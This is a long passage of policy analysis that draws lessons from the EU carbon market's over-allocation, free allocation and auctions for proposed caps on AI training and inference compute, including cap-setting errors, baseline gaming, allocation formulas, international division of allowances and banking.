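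The carbon price started at around €10 a tonne and rose towards €30, partly because expensive gas made power companies burn more coal. Traders knew the number of allowances but could only guess at emissions. On Tuesday 25 April 2006, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their sites had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allocations, and the price fell by about 10%. France, Spain and the Walloon region of Belgium soon released figures too. The price fell from €29.20 on Monday to €13.35 on Friday, and IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006) gives €11.50 for 2 May. The full data, which the European Commission published on 15 May and later updated, showed 2,088 million allowances for 2005 against emissions of 2,007 million tonnes.

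The cap for the whole first phase was 6,542 million tonnes and verified emissions were 6,093 million, according to the UK National Audit Office's review *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2009). The surplus of 449 million allowances, about 7% of emissions, was enough to drive the price to nearly zero because firms could not carry leftover allowances from 2007 into 2008 and did not need them before they expired.

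The national figures were much further off than the total. Lithuania's sites received about twice as many allowances as they needed in 2005, while British sites emitted 18% more than their allocation. The British government had aimed for emissions 8% below its forecast, but emissions over the three years were slightly above it. British power companies bought the allowances they lacked from firms in other countries, so the national errors partly cancelled out.

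### How much of the surplus was real abatement

Firms also have allowances left over when they cut their emissions, which is the purpose of the scheme. Ellerman and Buchner tried to distinguish surpluses caused by these cuts from surpluses caused by over-allocation.

To find over-allocation, Ellerman and Buchner divided each country's net surplus by the combined surplus of its sites that had allowances to spare. A ratio near 1 means that almost no site was short, which is hard to explain by abatement alone. Lithuania, where only three sites were short, had a ratio of almost exactly 1. The countries with ratios above 0.6 had a combined surplus of about 100 million allowances in 2005, which Ellerman and Buchner treat as the likely upper limit on over-allocation.

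To estimate abatement, Ellerman and Buchner started from the emissions data that governments had collected for the years around 2002, which showed about 2,078 million tonnes. They adjusted this for each country's economic growth and its trend in emissions per unit of output, and estimated that emissions in 2005 would have been 2,150 million tonnes without a carbon price. Actual emissions were 144 million tonnes lower, a reduction of almost 7%. However, the 2002 figures came from companies that had a reason to exaggerate, and if they were about 6% too high, there was no reduction at all. The two economists thought so much bias was unlikely and put abatement in 2005 at between 50 and 200 million tonnes. The published version, Ellerman and Buchner (2008), adds a second year of data and finds emissions about 3% below allocations over 2005 and 2006.

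Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, used past industrial emissions to estimate what each country would have emitted without the scheme. Over the three years, they found 376 million excess allowances and only 107 million tonnes of abatement. Abatement averaged 36 million tonnes a year, less than the low end of Ellerman and Buchner's range for 2005, though the carbon price was close to zero for part of the period. They also found 119 million tonnes of "emissions inflation", meaning emissions above what their model predicted without a carbon price.

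Because the baseline was missing, governments set the cap too high and economists could not say precisely what the scheme had achieved.

### The second surplus, from 2008

The EU had verified data when it set the caps for 2008–2012, and it expected them to bind. The financial crisis then hit, and emissions in the scheme fell by more than 11% in 2009, compared with about 4% in the rest of the economy. The European Commission's *The state of the European carbon market in 2012* (2012) says the crisis was clearly the major cause of the fall in emissions since 2008.

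The supply of allowances and credits in the EU carbon market rose from 2,076 million units in 2008 to 2,336 million in 2011, while emissions fell from 2,100 to 1,886 million tonnes. In most markets, sellers supply less when demand is weak. Much of the extra supply was international credits, which firms could buy from emission-cutting projects abroad, mainly in developing countries, and surrender in place of allowances. Each credit they used left one more allowance in the market. By early 2012 the surplus was 955 million allowances, and credits accounted for 549 million of that surplus. The Commission calculated that without credits the surplus it expected in 2020 would be about a quarter as large.

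Government support for renewable energy further reduced demand for allowances. *Trends and projections in the EU ETS in 2016* (Healy, Graichen and Gores, 2016) reports that the use of renewables almost doubled between 2005 and 2015. By 2014, emissions from power stations and factories were already below the cap for 2020.

In November 2012 the Commission expected a surplus of well over 1.5 billion allowances at the start of 2013, and possibly 2 billion. A Commission statement reposted by Mondo Visione put the surplus at the end of 2012 at almost two billion, and the campaign group Sandbag told Climate Home News that it was approaching the Commission's worst case. I4CE's *The EU ETS as bellwether of a flawed European Internal Energy Market* (2013) attributes 1,425 million to the second phase, including 1,059 million international credits. Most of the rest was third-phase allowances that governments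 had sold early.

Second-phase allowances had traded for some time at €25 to €28, but the price had fallen to about €11 by March 2009 and below €10 by late 2011. The Commission proposed to hold back 900 million allowances. *EU says emissions down, but pollution scheme falters* (2013) reported that the European Parliament narrowly rejected the plan in April 2013. The price then fell below €3. Lawmakers later agreed to delay the sales and then created a reserve to absorb part of the surplus. At the end of 2015, the surplus still equaled about a year's emissions, and allowances cost around €8.

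### Forecast errors in a compute cap

In both phases, lawmakers fixed the number of allowances years ahead based on what they expected firms to emit, so any error in the forecast carried over into the cap. Europe's power stations and steelworks change slowly, so even bad forecasts missed total emissions by a modest percentage. Training compute multiplies from year to year, so an error in its forecast growth rate would compound and make the cap less accurate each year.

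Suppose developers use one unit of training compute in the year before trading starts. The regulator expects use to quadruple every year and sets the cap at that forecast because it wants a gentle start. Without a cap, use would only triple each year.

| Year of trading | Cap (fourfold growth) | Use (threefold growth) | Cap divided by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 1.8 |
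| 3 | 64 | 27 | 2.4 |

By the third year, developers have 2.4 times as many allowances as they would use. In the EU's first phase, the ratio was 1.07. Over the three years, the regulator issues 84 units and developers use 39. If they can save the remaining 45, they will have enough to cover the third year's use one and two-thirds times.

The cap would have to be at least 58% below the forecast to bind in the third year.

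A regulator could also easily mistake threefold growth for fourfold. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold yearly growth is a trend over several years, and according to Ho, training compute hardly grew in the year before his review. Some of Europe's 25 national forecasts were too high and others too low. A compute regulator, however, would be forecasting for a few companies that depend on the same chip factories and many of the same investors, so its errors would probably all be in the same direction.

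Overlapping policies could also create a large surplus of allowances. If a legislature set a compute cap and later adopted Larsen and Dean's 15% limit, the company in their illustration would have to cut its research compute by 77% and would have many allowances to sell. Christoph's risk multipliers resemble the international credits, since every low multiplier frees allowances for other developers.

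Setting the cap too low is just as large an error. Suppose the regulator expects threefold growth and wants a mild cut of 10% in the third year, so it sets the cap at 24.3 units. Developers turn out to want 64. The cap then cuts training compute by 62%, and the price of an allowance rises to whatever the most eager developers will pay. Companies that have built data centres for 64 units must find other uses for the chips, and smaller developers may be unable to afford any training.

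A cap that is accidentally too tight is easier to correct than one that is too loose, because firms rarely object when the regulator sells extra allowances. Taking allowances back is harder. When some people proposed this in 2006, Grubb and Neuhoff warned that firms that had cut their emissions would feel punished, and that later adjustments could undermine the confidence firms need to invest. A tight cap is also the safer mistake for anyone who supports limiting compute because of catastrophic risk. It would still put the scheme at political risk, since a cap six times as severe as promised gives opponents a good argument for repeal.

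### Reporting before trading

Europe corrected one of its mistakes in the second phase, when the Commission compared the national plans with verified emissions and cut the proposed caps by 10.5% on average. *The EU Emissions Trading Scheme in numbers* (Graichen and Graichen, 2007) calculates that the resulting caps were 49 million tonnes a year below the average verified emissions of 2005 and 2006, or about 133 million below after an adjustment for sites that joined the scheme. The Commission could not predict a recession from data on past emissions.

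Compute reports would have the same limitation. If a regulator overestimates current use by 20% and gets the growth rate right, the cap will be 20% too high every year. An audit removes this error but not the one in the table, which grows from 33% in the first year to 137% in the third.

The most concrete proposal for collecting the figures is the AI Futures Project's system of audited disclosures, which would come first in Larsen and Dean's plan. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes separate figures for the compute used for AI research and development, safety research and serving customers. Auditors would check them against the company's stock of chips, ideally with government support. Lifland regards the disclosures as necessary for almost any restriction on AI development short of switching off the chips, though he has medium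 confidence in the arguments.

In the procedure Larsen and Dean describe, a company first logs every job on its chips in a database, with the type of work, the user, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. It then converts the hours into H100-equivalents and sorts the jobs by purpose, using both AI and human review. Work counts as capabilities research if it helps at all to make models more capable, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments, data preparation, training runs and the internal use of models for any of these. Idle chips are a separate category. Finally, the company publishes each category's share of the total.

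To set a cap from these disclosures, a regulator would need totals, but the published figures are percentages. The database would contain those totals in chip-hours, and if it also recorded how heavily each job used its chips, the regulator could convert them into FLOP. The regulator would also need clearer categories. Larsen and Dean concede that they have no precise definition of capabilities research, and think the exact boundary is not very important provided that nobody can do much capabilities work on the other side of it. The boundary would matter more in a market, because companies will argue over it job by job once each unit costs money. A detailed log would at least let the regulator recalculate past use under whatever definition it adopts.

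An allowance market needs published figures for at least the industry's total compute use, although Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential. Traders in the European carbon market went sixteen months without reliable emissions figures, then corrected their prices in four days, partly as individual governments released their own numbers. If the regulator published a verified total every quarter, on a date known in advance, prices could adjust in smaller steps.

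Four quarterly reports would also give three measurements of growth, which is little to base a forecast on but more than Europe had in 2004. But training compute could triple during that year of reporting, before the first allowance was issued, whereas Europe's emissions would have changed little in a year.

### Choosing the baseline year

If firms expect a year's compute use to determine their future allowances, they have a reason to use more that year. Grubb and Neuhoff raised the same objection in 2006 to proposals that would have based second-phase allowances on 2005 emissions. An AI laboratory can raise its baseline just by keeping its chips busy, whereas a steelworks has to make more steel and find buyers for it. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of the company's compute is idle, and using all of it for research would raise recorded research use by 11%.

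To prevent this, the regulator could take its baseline from a year that ended before anyone proposed the scheme and reconstruct compute use in that year from cloud bills and data-centre logs. But with use tripling each year, a baseline from two years ago would be only a ninth of current use.

A single year can also be unrepresentative. In 2005 heavy rain filled Scandinavia's hydroelectric reservoirs, so power stations in Denmark and Finland had allowances to spare. The next summer was dry, so the same stations had to generate much more and their owners bought allowances. The compute use of a laboratory that trains one huge model every eighteen months would be equally uneven from year to year.

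Grubb and Neuhoff suggest, as a partial solution, that governments use recent data only to set the total and divide the allowances among firms on some other basis. The data then need not distort firms' behaviour. This works best when no firm is large enough to move the total. Among five equal laboratories, one that inflates its use by 10% raises the total by 2%, and if all five do so, the cap is 10% too high. That error is small compared with the error from a wrong growth rate, so a regulator could reasonably accept some inflation to get current figures.

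### Shorter periods and lower caps

The EU limited the damage from its first surplus by keeping the first phase short. *The European Union's CO2 Cap-and-Trade System in Perspective* (Ellerman and Joskow, 2008) describes that phase, which ran from 2005 to 2007, as a rehearsal meant mainly to build the infrastructure and gain experience before the Kyoto targets took effect. It succeeded by that standard, and the surplus did not carry over into the second phase because the leftover allowances expired.

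Three years is too long for a trial period in a compute market. In the example where compute is expected to grow fourfold a year but grows threefold, a cap fixed for one year ends 33% too high, and one fixed for six months ends about 15% too high. The error falls to about 7%, the size of the surplus in Europe's first phase, only if the period is cut to three months. But a large training run can last longer than that, and its developer would have to start without knowing how many allowances it could get to finish. Each new period would also bring another round of lobbying. A first period of one year, with quarterly reports, is probably the shortest that developers could plan around.

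The regulator could instead set the cap below current use, which would avoid relying on a growth forecast. Europe tried this in the second phase of its carbon market and still had a surplus, because emissions fell and credits added to the supply. Growing demand for compute would provide a much larger margin against a surplus. If the cap stays at 90% of current use, developers who would otherwise have tripled their compute every year can use only about 3% of what they want by the third year. Allowances would be left over only if demand fell below its current level. However, such a cap is close to a freeze, and many supporters of a slowdown want something milder.

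The regulator could compromise by starting from verified current use and letting the cap grow more slowly than the lowest credible forecast. If the cap doubled every year, it would reach 8 units in the third year and would bind whether developers wanted 27 or 64. The regulator could be fairly confident that the cap would slow developers down, but would not know by how much, since the cut would be 70% in the first case and 88% in the second. Unused allowances would still accumulate in a year when training compute hardly grew, like the one Ho described.

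## Who gets the allowances first: past use, benchmarks or auctions

After fixing the cap, the regulator must decide who gets the allowances first. In the earlier example, it issues 10,000 allowances of 10²⁴ FLOP each. At the invented value of $1.5 million each used earlier, a year's allowances are worth $15 billion. The regulator can give them to developers according to past use, give them away according to output, or sell them.

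### Three ways to divide a cap

Grandfathering gives firms free allowances in proportion to their past use. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, write the allocation *A* as *γ* × *H*, where *H* is a company's use in a baseline period and *γ* is a fraction below one. Suppose three laboratories used enough compute in the baseline year to need 6,000, 4,000 and 2,500 allowances. With *γ* = 0.8, they receive 4,800, 3,200 and 2,000, for a total of 10,000, which is the cap. A laboratory founded later receives nothing and has to buy from the other three.

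Benchmarking also gives allowances away, but at a standard rate per unit of output. Suppose the standard for cement is 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product (these figures are also invented). Two plants that each make a million tonnes get 700,000 allowances each, whereas grandfathering would give more to the plant with higher past emissions. If one plant emits 800,000 tonnes, it must buy another 100,000 allowances. If the other emits 650,000, it can sell 50,000.

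In an auction, firms pay for allowances, and the regulator fills the highest bids first. Suppose it offers 100 allowances. One laboratory bids for 60 at $3 million each, a second for 50 at $2 million, and a third for 40 at $1.5 million. The first laboratory gets its 60, the second gets the remaining 40, and the third gets none. In a uniform-price auction like the EU's, both winners pay $2 million per allowance, the lowest successful bid.

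### Why free allowances need not change how much firms use

In the simplest economic model, a firm that receives free allowances uses no more of them than it would if it had to buy them. Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that, under certain conditions, the initial holder of a property right does not affect efficiency. W. David Montgomery proved a similar result for pollution permits in 1972. Hahn and Stavins (2011), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property, meaning that firms meet the cap at the lowest total cost and the final distribution of allowances is the same whoever received them first.

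The proof for a single firm takes two lines. Let *V*(*x*) be the value to the firm of using *x* units, *p* the price of an allowance and *F* the number it gets free. Its profit is

*V*(*x*) − *p*(*x* − *F*) = *V*(*x*) − *px* + *pF*

The last term doesn't depend on how much the firm uses, so the firm increases *x* until one more unit is worth exactly *p*, whatever *F* is. A free allowance costs as much to use as a bought one, because a firm that uses it can no longer sell it. Free allocation therefore makes the firm richer but doesn't change its use. Legislators can hand out allowances to win support for the scheme without making the cuts more expensive.

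The result can fail for several reasons, which Hahn and Stavins discuss in a column for the economics website VoxEU. A firm that holds enough allowances to move the price may withhold some from sale. This matters for compute because the market would have only a few large holders. High trading costs also keep firms tied to their initial allocations, and a start-up with a good use for an allowance may be unable to borrow the money to buy one. Firms that doubt whether they can buy allowances next year may hoard the ones they have. Some managers also use their free allowances without considering how much they could sell them for.

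The condition a regulator is most likely to break by choice is that *F* must not depend on what the firm does now. Economists call it updating when a firm's current use raises its future free allocation. If each unit used this year adds *r* allowances to next year's free allocation, using a unit effectively costs only *p*(1 − *r*), assuming a steady price and ignoring interest. With *r* = 0.9, a firm that pays $1.5 million for an allowance expects to get $1.35 million back in free allowances the next year.

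### What European power companies did with free allowances

In the first phase of the EU carbon market, governments gave out more than 2.2 billion allowances a year, almost all of them free and about 60% of them to power companies. A coal-fired station emits roughly 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so at €20 a tonne, each megawatt-hour uses €17 of allowances that the owner could have sold. The owner therefore offers electricity only at a price that covers the fuel plus €17. When that station is the most expensive one running, it sets the price for the whole market, and customers pay the extra €17 on every megawatt-hour, including those from nuclear plants and dams.

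Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*, estimated how much of the allowance cost power companies passed on to customers. They compared German and Dutch prices during 2005 for electricity to be delivered in 2006 with the cost of fuel and allowances. The estimated shares were 60% in German off-peak prices, 117% in German peak prices, 80% in Dutch off-peak prices and 78% in Dutch peak prices, which they summarise as 60 to 100%. The 117% figure probably includes some of that year's rise in gas prices. The estimates also depend on the months chosen. When only January to July is used, the Dutch peak figure falls to 38%, perhaps because traders took time to learn.

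The second comparison was between German spot prices in each hour and prices in the same hour of 2004, before the scheme began. Power companies passed on only part of the cost of allowances in January 2005 and nearly all of it later. They passed on somewhat less in September, when Germans were publicly debating whether companies should charge for allowances they had received free.

Sijm and colleagues then modelled the Belgian, French, German and Dutch power markets to estimate the profits. At an allowance price of €20 a tonne, the free allowances were worth between €5.3 billion and €7.7 billion a year to power companies. In a competitive market where customers did not cut their consumption, profits would have risen by another €5.9 billion even if companies had bought every allowance, because nuclear stations and other clean plants sold their electricity at the higher price. This second gain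 would have shrunk to €1.7 billion if demand responded strongly, and become a small loss if the large companies were already using their market power. Some coal-heavy producers, such as STEAG and Vattenfall Europe, would have lost money without free allowances, but governments could have compensated them with much less than they gave the whole industry.

The independence result predicts these windfalls, although people often describe them as a failure of the carbon market. Power companies ran their stations as if they had paid for the allowances, which makes the cap cheap to meet, and kept the windfall. Sijm and colleagues give updating as one reason for pass-through below 100%. Companies that expected their current output to count towards later allocations had a reason to produce more and charge less.

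An AI developer would pass on the cost of a training allowance differently from a power station, which needs more allowances for every megawatt-hour it sells. The developer needs them once per model, however many questions customers ask. The price of a query would therefore not rise automatically with the price of an allowance, but only if the cap left customers with fewer good models to choose from. Existing laboratories would still receive an asset worth $15 billion a year in the example, and they could earn more if the cap kept competitors out. Allowances for inference would affect prices as those for electricity do, because each answer would use some up.

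### How the EU moved to auctions

In 2013 the EU stopped giving most power companies free allowances for electricity, with temporary exceptions for some poorer member states that were modernising their power stations. These companies could raise their prices whether or not they paid for allowances, and few of their customers could buy electricity from outside Europe. EU law now requires 57% of the cap for 2021 to 2030 to be auctioned, but lets that share fall by up to three percentage points if industry would otherwise receive too few free allowances.

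Steel, cement and chemical producers compete with foreign firms that pay no carbon price. If they raised their prices, production and its emissions might move abroad, which economists call carbon leakage. These industries therefore still get free allowances. The Commission sets a benchmark for each product from the average emissions of the most efficient 10% of European plants. It multiplies this by each plant's past output and then by a factor for the risk of leakage. The factor is 100% for sectors on an official leakage list. For other sectors it fell from 80% in 2013 to 30% by 2020, and for most of them it will reach zero by 2030. If the total exceeds industry's share of the cap, the Commission reduces every plant's allocation by the same proportion.

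Nearly all large industrial emitters got onto the list of industries at risk of relocating, so the exemption became the normal treatment of heavy industry. A compute regulator that offered free allowances to developers on the same grounds should expect every developer to qualify.

The EU measures past output as an average over several years, but it changes the allocation if a plant's recent output, measured over two years, moves more than 15% away from that average. This weak form of updating is meant to prevent leakage. A free allocation that a firm keeps whatever happens does nothing to prevent it, because the owner can close the plant, sell the allowances and build another plant abroad. To keep production in Europe, the allowances have to depend on production, which makes them a subsidy for it.

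The EU is now replacing free allocation with a charge at the border. Since January 2026, importers of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have had to pay for the emissions from making them, at a price tied to the EU carbon price. A law adopted in 2023 withdraws 2.5% of the free allowances for these goods in 2026, 48.5% by 2030 and all of them by 2034. Foreign and European producers will then face the same carbon price in the European market, so producers will not need free allowances to stay in the EU.

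A compute scheme could copy the border charge by requiring a foreign developer to surrender allowances for a model's training before offering it to domestic customers. This would depend on knowing how much compute the developer used abroad, and it would not cover a model trained abroad and kept for internal use.

### Bornstein and Bedi's model

Bornstein and Bedi have the most explicit allocation formula of any AI proposal. They want to save energy and help universities and smaller companies compete, and they cap inference, since they think a cap on all development compute would be harsh and would damage research. (They also published the proposal as a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under the title *We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*.) All allowances would be free, because otherwise companies might move to another country. Equal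 shares would force OpenAI to turn away users, so the regulator would use a benchmark:

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

*A* is the company's allowances, measured in power. *O* is its output, which Bornstein and Bedi define as the number of FLOP it uses. *B* is the standard amount of power per FLOP. *C* is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator could raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish earlier violations. A company whose own chips need power *E* per FLOP can then perform *F* = *A*/*E* FLOP.

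With *C* = 1, a company as efficient as the benchmark gets enough allowances for all the FLOP it already uses. If every company doubles its use, the formula doubles the allowances, so the regulator would have to add a cap, as the EU does when it reduces everyone's allocation to fit the total. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall every year as chips improve, and the number of FLOP to fall with it, but if *B* and *E* both halve, *F* stays the same.

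To predict how companies would respond, they assume that a model's loss falls as 1/*x*^*k* when the company uses *x* FLOP, and that each FLOP costs *a* in electricity and other expenses. Without a scheme, the company maximises −*x*^(−*k*) − *ax* and chooses

*x*\* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

With a scheme, it can buy or sell allowances at a price *b* per FLOP, so it maximises −*x*^(−*k*) − *ax* + *b*(*F* − *x*). It gains from one more FLOP until *kx*^(−*k*−1) = *a* + *b*, which gives

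*x*\* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

If *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, in arbitrary units, the company uses √(1/0.01) = 10 without a scheme. Bornstein and Bedi set *b* to the square root of *a* in one of their charts. That makes *b* 0.1 here, and use falls to √(1/0.11), or about 3.0.

The answer does not depend on the free allocation *F*, which is the independence result again. A company uses 3.0 whether *F* is 2 or 10, but it buys 1.0 in the first case and sells 7.0 in the second. With *F* = 10, it is better off than it was without the scheme, as is any company with *F* above about 4.6. Bornstein and Bedi present this gain as an attraction.

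Not every company can be a seller, though. If they were identical and each received 10, they would all try to sell 7.0, nobody would buy, and the price would drop to zero. They would pay 0.1 only if the regulator issued 3.0 to each of them. If it issued 5.0 to each, the price would be 0.03. In a real market the cap determines the price, but in this model the price *b* is chosen in advance. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies use fewer FLOP under their scheme, but the proof only requires *b* to be greater than zero, so it would hold equally for a tax of *b* on each FLOP.

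Their analysis covers a single year, so it also leaves out updating, which their formula creates. Because *O* is the company's own use, a company that uses more this year will get more allowances when the regulator next applies the formula. They mention California's carbon market, where the benchmark is 90% of average efficiency. Suppose a similar rule for compute returned 90% of each extra FLOP's allowance through next year's allocation. The net allowance price per FLOP would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and use would rise to √(1/0.02), or 7.1, so the scheme would lose more than half its effect. If the rule returned 100%, use would return to 10.

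If the regulator also enforces a real cap, total use cannot rise, so the price of allowances has to.

| | Allowance price *b* | Net cost of one more FLOP | Use per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Assumed price, allocation fixed | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| Assumed price, 90% returned next year | 0.1 | 0.02 | 7.1 |
| Cap of 3.0 per company, 90% returned next year | 1.0 | 0.11 | 3.0 |

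The price in the last row is ten times as high. Established companies can tolerate this because they expect to get back 0.9 of every 1.0 they spend. A university that gets no free allowances pays the full 1.0, and so does a start-up that runs out of money before next year's allocation arrives. Updating under a firm cap therefore hurts the small organisations that Bornstein and Bedi set out to help.

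### Past use as a basis for training allowances

Grandfathering strengthens the incentive to inflate the baseline year, because each laboratory's recorded use determines how many free allowances it gets. On the earlier figures, an extra 10²⁴ FLOP in the baseline year costs a laboratory a little over $500,000 in chips. Suppose laboratories know in advance that the regulator will give out free allowances for 80% of baseline use every year for three years. The extra compute then earns the laboratory 2.4 allowances worth $3.6 million, so it would make a large profit even if the resulting model had no value.

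A regulator can weaken the incentive to inflate past use by fixing the total first and dividing it among laboratories in proportion to their past use. If one of five equal laboratories doubles its use, its share rises from 20% to 33%. If all five double, each share stays at 20%, but the industry has trained with twice as much compute in the year before the cap. Laboratories would probably use the extra compute to train bigger models, which would still exist after the cap took effect. A steelworks that inflated its baseline in 2004, by contrast, added some carbon dioxide to a very large existing stock.

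An older baseline would avoid the build-up, but it would give most of the allowances to whoever was ahead at the time. A laboratory that has since abandoned frontier training could then support itself by selling its allowances. That is harmless if the independence result holds, but it would be hard to defend to voters.

Benchmarking is difficult because it needs a measure of output. For a cement plant that is cement, but training uses FLOP as an input and produces a model. Rewarding the model's capability would encourage what most supporters of a cap want to slow down. Using revenue or customers served as the measure would favour companies with popular products, which is less dangerous but has little to do with how efficiently they train. Treating FLOP as the output, as Bornstein and Bedi do for inference, turns benchmarking into grandfathering with a bonus for efficient chips.

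Free allocation does little to keep developers in the country unless they lose the allowances if they leave. Training is easier to move than steelmaking, because a developer can rent chips abroad and send the data over a cable. To keep developers from leaving, the regulator would have to make the allowances conditional on continued domestic training, which would subsidize that training.

### Auctions, new entrants and reserves

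Auctions need no baseline, so a laboratory gains nothing by inflating its past use, and the government collects the $15 billion. The usual objection is that they favour companies with cash. A start-up that needs 500 allowances must raise $750 million before it has a model to sell, a sum the largest technology companies could easily afford. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts their spending on computing clusters this year at about $670 billion, roughly 45 times what the whole auction would raise.

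But the start-up would need those 500 allowances under grandfathering too. It would have to buy them from laboratories that received them free and compete with it for customers, and they could refuse to sell. An auction at least offers the start-up the same price as everyone else, from a seller that doesn't compete with it. To address the shortage of cash, the regulator could also let small bidders pay in instalments as the training run proceeds.

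From 2013 to 2020, European law set aside 5% of the emissions cap for new and expanded plants. In the compute example, 5% is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about what xAI used to train Grok 4. A reserve of that size could let one new developer a year train a model at the 2025 frontier, or give a useful amount to several smaller ones. It would need strict ownership rules, since an existing laboratory could set up a subsidiary and call it an entrant. The regulator would also have to decide whether entrants may sell their allowances. Bornstein and Bedi want small companies to earn money by selling their surplus. But if entrants can sell a whole free allocation on the first day, people will found companies just to do so, and the compute will go to the highest bidder.

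A second reserve could serve public research. The American government's *2025 AI Action Plan* calls for giving researchers more access to private computing, models and data through a pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource. Under a cap, a university would need an allowance as well as chips for each large run. Setting aside 1% of the cap would cover 100 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Few academic projects need that much compute, so a scheme that exempted smaller runs would not affect most of them. The reserve would mainly help safety researchers who need to train a near-frontier model to study it. These allowances should not be tradable, since a university short of money would be tempted to sell them.

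The revenue a government loses by giving allowances away depends on how tight the cap is. If the American robot cap in the AI Futures Project's story quadruples to 80 million in 2032, selling permits for the 60 million new robots at $200,000 each would raise $12 trillion. This money funds a citizens' dividend that many people would depend on, since only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Free permits would send the money to the owners of robot factories and data centres instead. Grandfathering would also work against another aim of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, to have dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

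### Christoph's case for auctions and risk weights

Christoph favours auctions mainly because of what the revenue could fund. He argues that most countries are price takers in AI, because they depend on a few others for chips and cloud computing and have little influence over how anyone develops the technology. If auction revenue paid for those countries to have their own auditors, governments could recognise one another's audits, and developers would not need a separate inspection everywhere they operate. He sees this as an alternative for middle powers that can neither accept complete dependence nor afford to build everything themselves. He does not explain why the countries that host the large laboratories would give away the revenue.

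Christoph's argument for his risk weights is stronger. Companies can currently cut safety work without penalty, and outsiders struggle to tell real effort from public relations. The multiplier puts a price on that work. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 saves a laboratory 50 allowances on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, or $75 million at $1.5 million each, which the laboratory can compare with the cost of the safeguards. Christoph likens this to banking, where regulators require more capital against riskier loans. He admits that banks game those weights, but concludes that an imperfect price is better than none.

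The laboratory saves the same $75 million whether it buys its allowances or receives them free, because it can either buy 50 fewer or sell 50 more. Risk weights therefore work with both auctions and free allocation, provided that next year's free allocation does not depend on how many allowances a laboratory surrenders this year. If it did, a careful laboratory that surrendered fewer would also receive fewer and lose most of its savings, a risk that auctions remove.

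Bornstein and Bedi's assistance factor *C* looks similar to Christoph's multiplier, but it doesn't change the cost of a further FLOP, apart from any updating. A higher *C* gives the company more free allowances, whereas a lower multiplier makes each further FLOP cheaper. A regulator could therefore use *C* to reward safety without encouraging safer laboratories to train more.

### Dividing a cap between countries

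Under an international cap, governments would have to divide the allowances among themselves before any of them could divide its share among firms. Two possible rules are an equal amount per person and a share based on the compute each country already has. China and the United States would have trouble agreeing on either.

Plan A would cap both robots and compute. China has far more industrial robots than the United States, so it has reason to object to a per-head limit, which would reduce its lead. The United States would object to freezing each country's robot count at its level when the agreement was signed, since that would make China's lead permanent. The positions are reversed for compute. The United States hosted nearly 75% of advanced AI clusters in May 2025, by the Carnegie Endowment's count, so it would gain from shares based on current stock, and China would reject them. A per-head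 rule would give the United States about 4% of the compute, since it has about 4% of the world's people.

Each country would prefer a different rule for each cap, so negotiators might trade concessions on one cap for concessions on the other. They would still have to agree on how to value robots against data centres.

According to the independence result, the initial division of allowances should affect only who pays whom. If American laboratories did three-quarters of the training and received 4% of the 10,000 allowances, they would have to buy about 7,100 from other countries. This would cost them roughly $10.7 billion a year, a small sum beside what the companies spend on data centres. Training would continue where it is now, and India and Nigeria would collect much of the money. But governments that regard AI as a source of military power will not treat allowances as an ordinary import.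 China might refuse to sell at any price, and Congress might forbid American laboratories to depend on a rival's permission. Without trade between countries, the initial division would determine how much training each country may do, so governments would be arguing about the balance of power when they negotiated it.

Basing each country's share on its current stock of chips also repeats the problem with grandfathering on a larger scale, because governments that expect such a rule gain by building as much as they can before signing. The Carnegie Endowment describes China as already mobilising to close the gap and the Gulf states as offering energy and capital to attract developers. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a chip in Abu Dhabi owned by an American company counts towards the American or the Emirati share.

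The EU settled a milder version of this dispute by combining two criteria. Since 2021 it has divided 90% of the allowances for auction among member states according to their emissions in the scheme's early years, and given the other 10% to poorer members. If a compute agreement allocated 90% by current stock and 10% by population, the United States would get about 68% of the allowances. With equal weights it would get about 40%. Climate negotiators have also discussed starting from current emissions and moving gradually to equal shares per person. European governments could accept their compromise because they share a court, a budget and a common market, and none of them expected to fight another over carbon. If the United States agreed to move gradually from 75% of compute allowances towards 4%, it would be accepting the loss of its lead on a published timetable.

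## Saving allowances for later years and borrowing from future ones

Carbon markets let firms keep unused allowances for later years, which economists call banking. Bornstein and Bedi copy this rule for their inference allowances, although their single-year model leaves banking out. Christoph does not mention banking. It is one of the riskier features to copy for training compute, because the longer a firm saves an allowance, the more capable a model it can train with it.

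### Why permit markets allow saving

Suppose a power company can avoid a tonne of emissions for €20 this year but expects to pay €60 next year, when the cap tightens. If it cuts one extra tonne now and saves the allowance, it can skip the €60 cut later. As other firms do the same, cuts become dearer this year and cheaper next year. At an interest rate of 5%, firms stop saving more once next year's price is only 5% above this year's:

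*P*ₜ₊₁ = (1 + *r*) × *P*ₜ

Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, found that a market with both banking and borrowing meets its total limit at the lowest cost, and that the allowance price rises at the rate of interest. Harold Hotelling had derived the same rule in 1931 for oil, coal and other resources that run out. Cronshaw and Brown-Kruse (1996), in *Regulated Firms in Pollution Permit Markets with Banking*, add that firms will not save allowances if the price rises at less than the rate of interest. In practice, that rate includes a premium for risk because future prices are uncertain.

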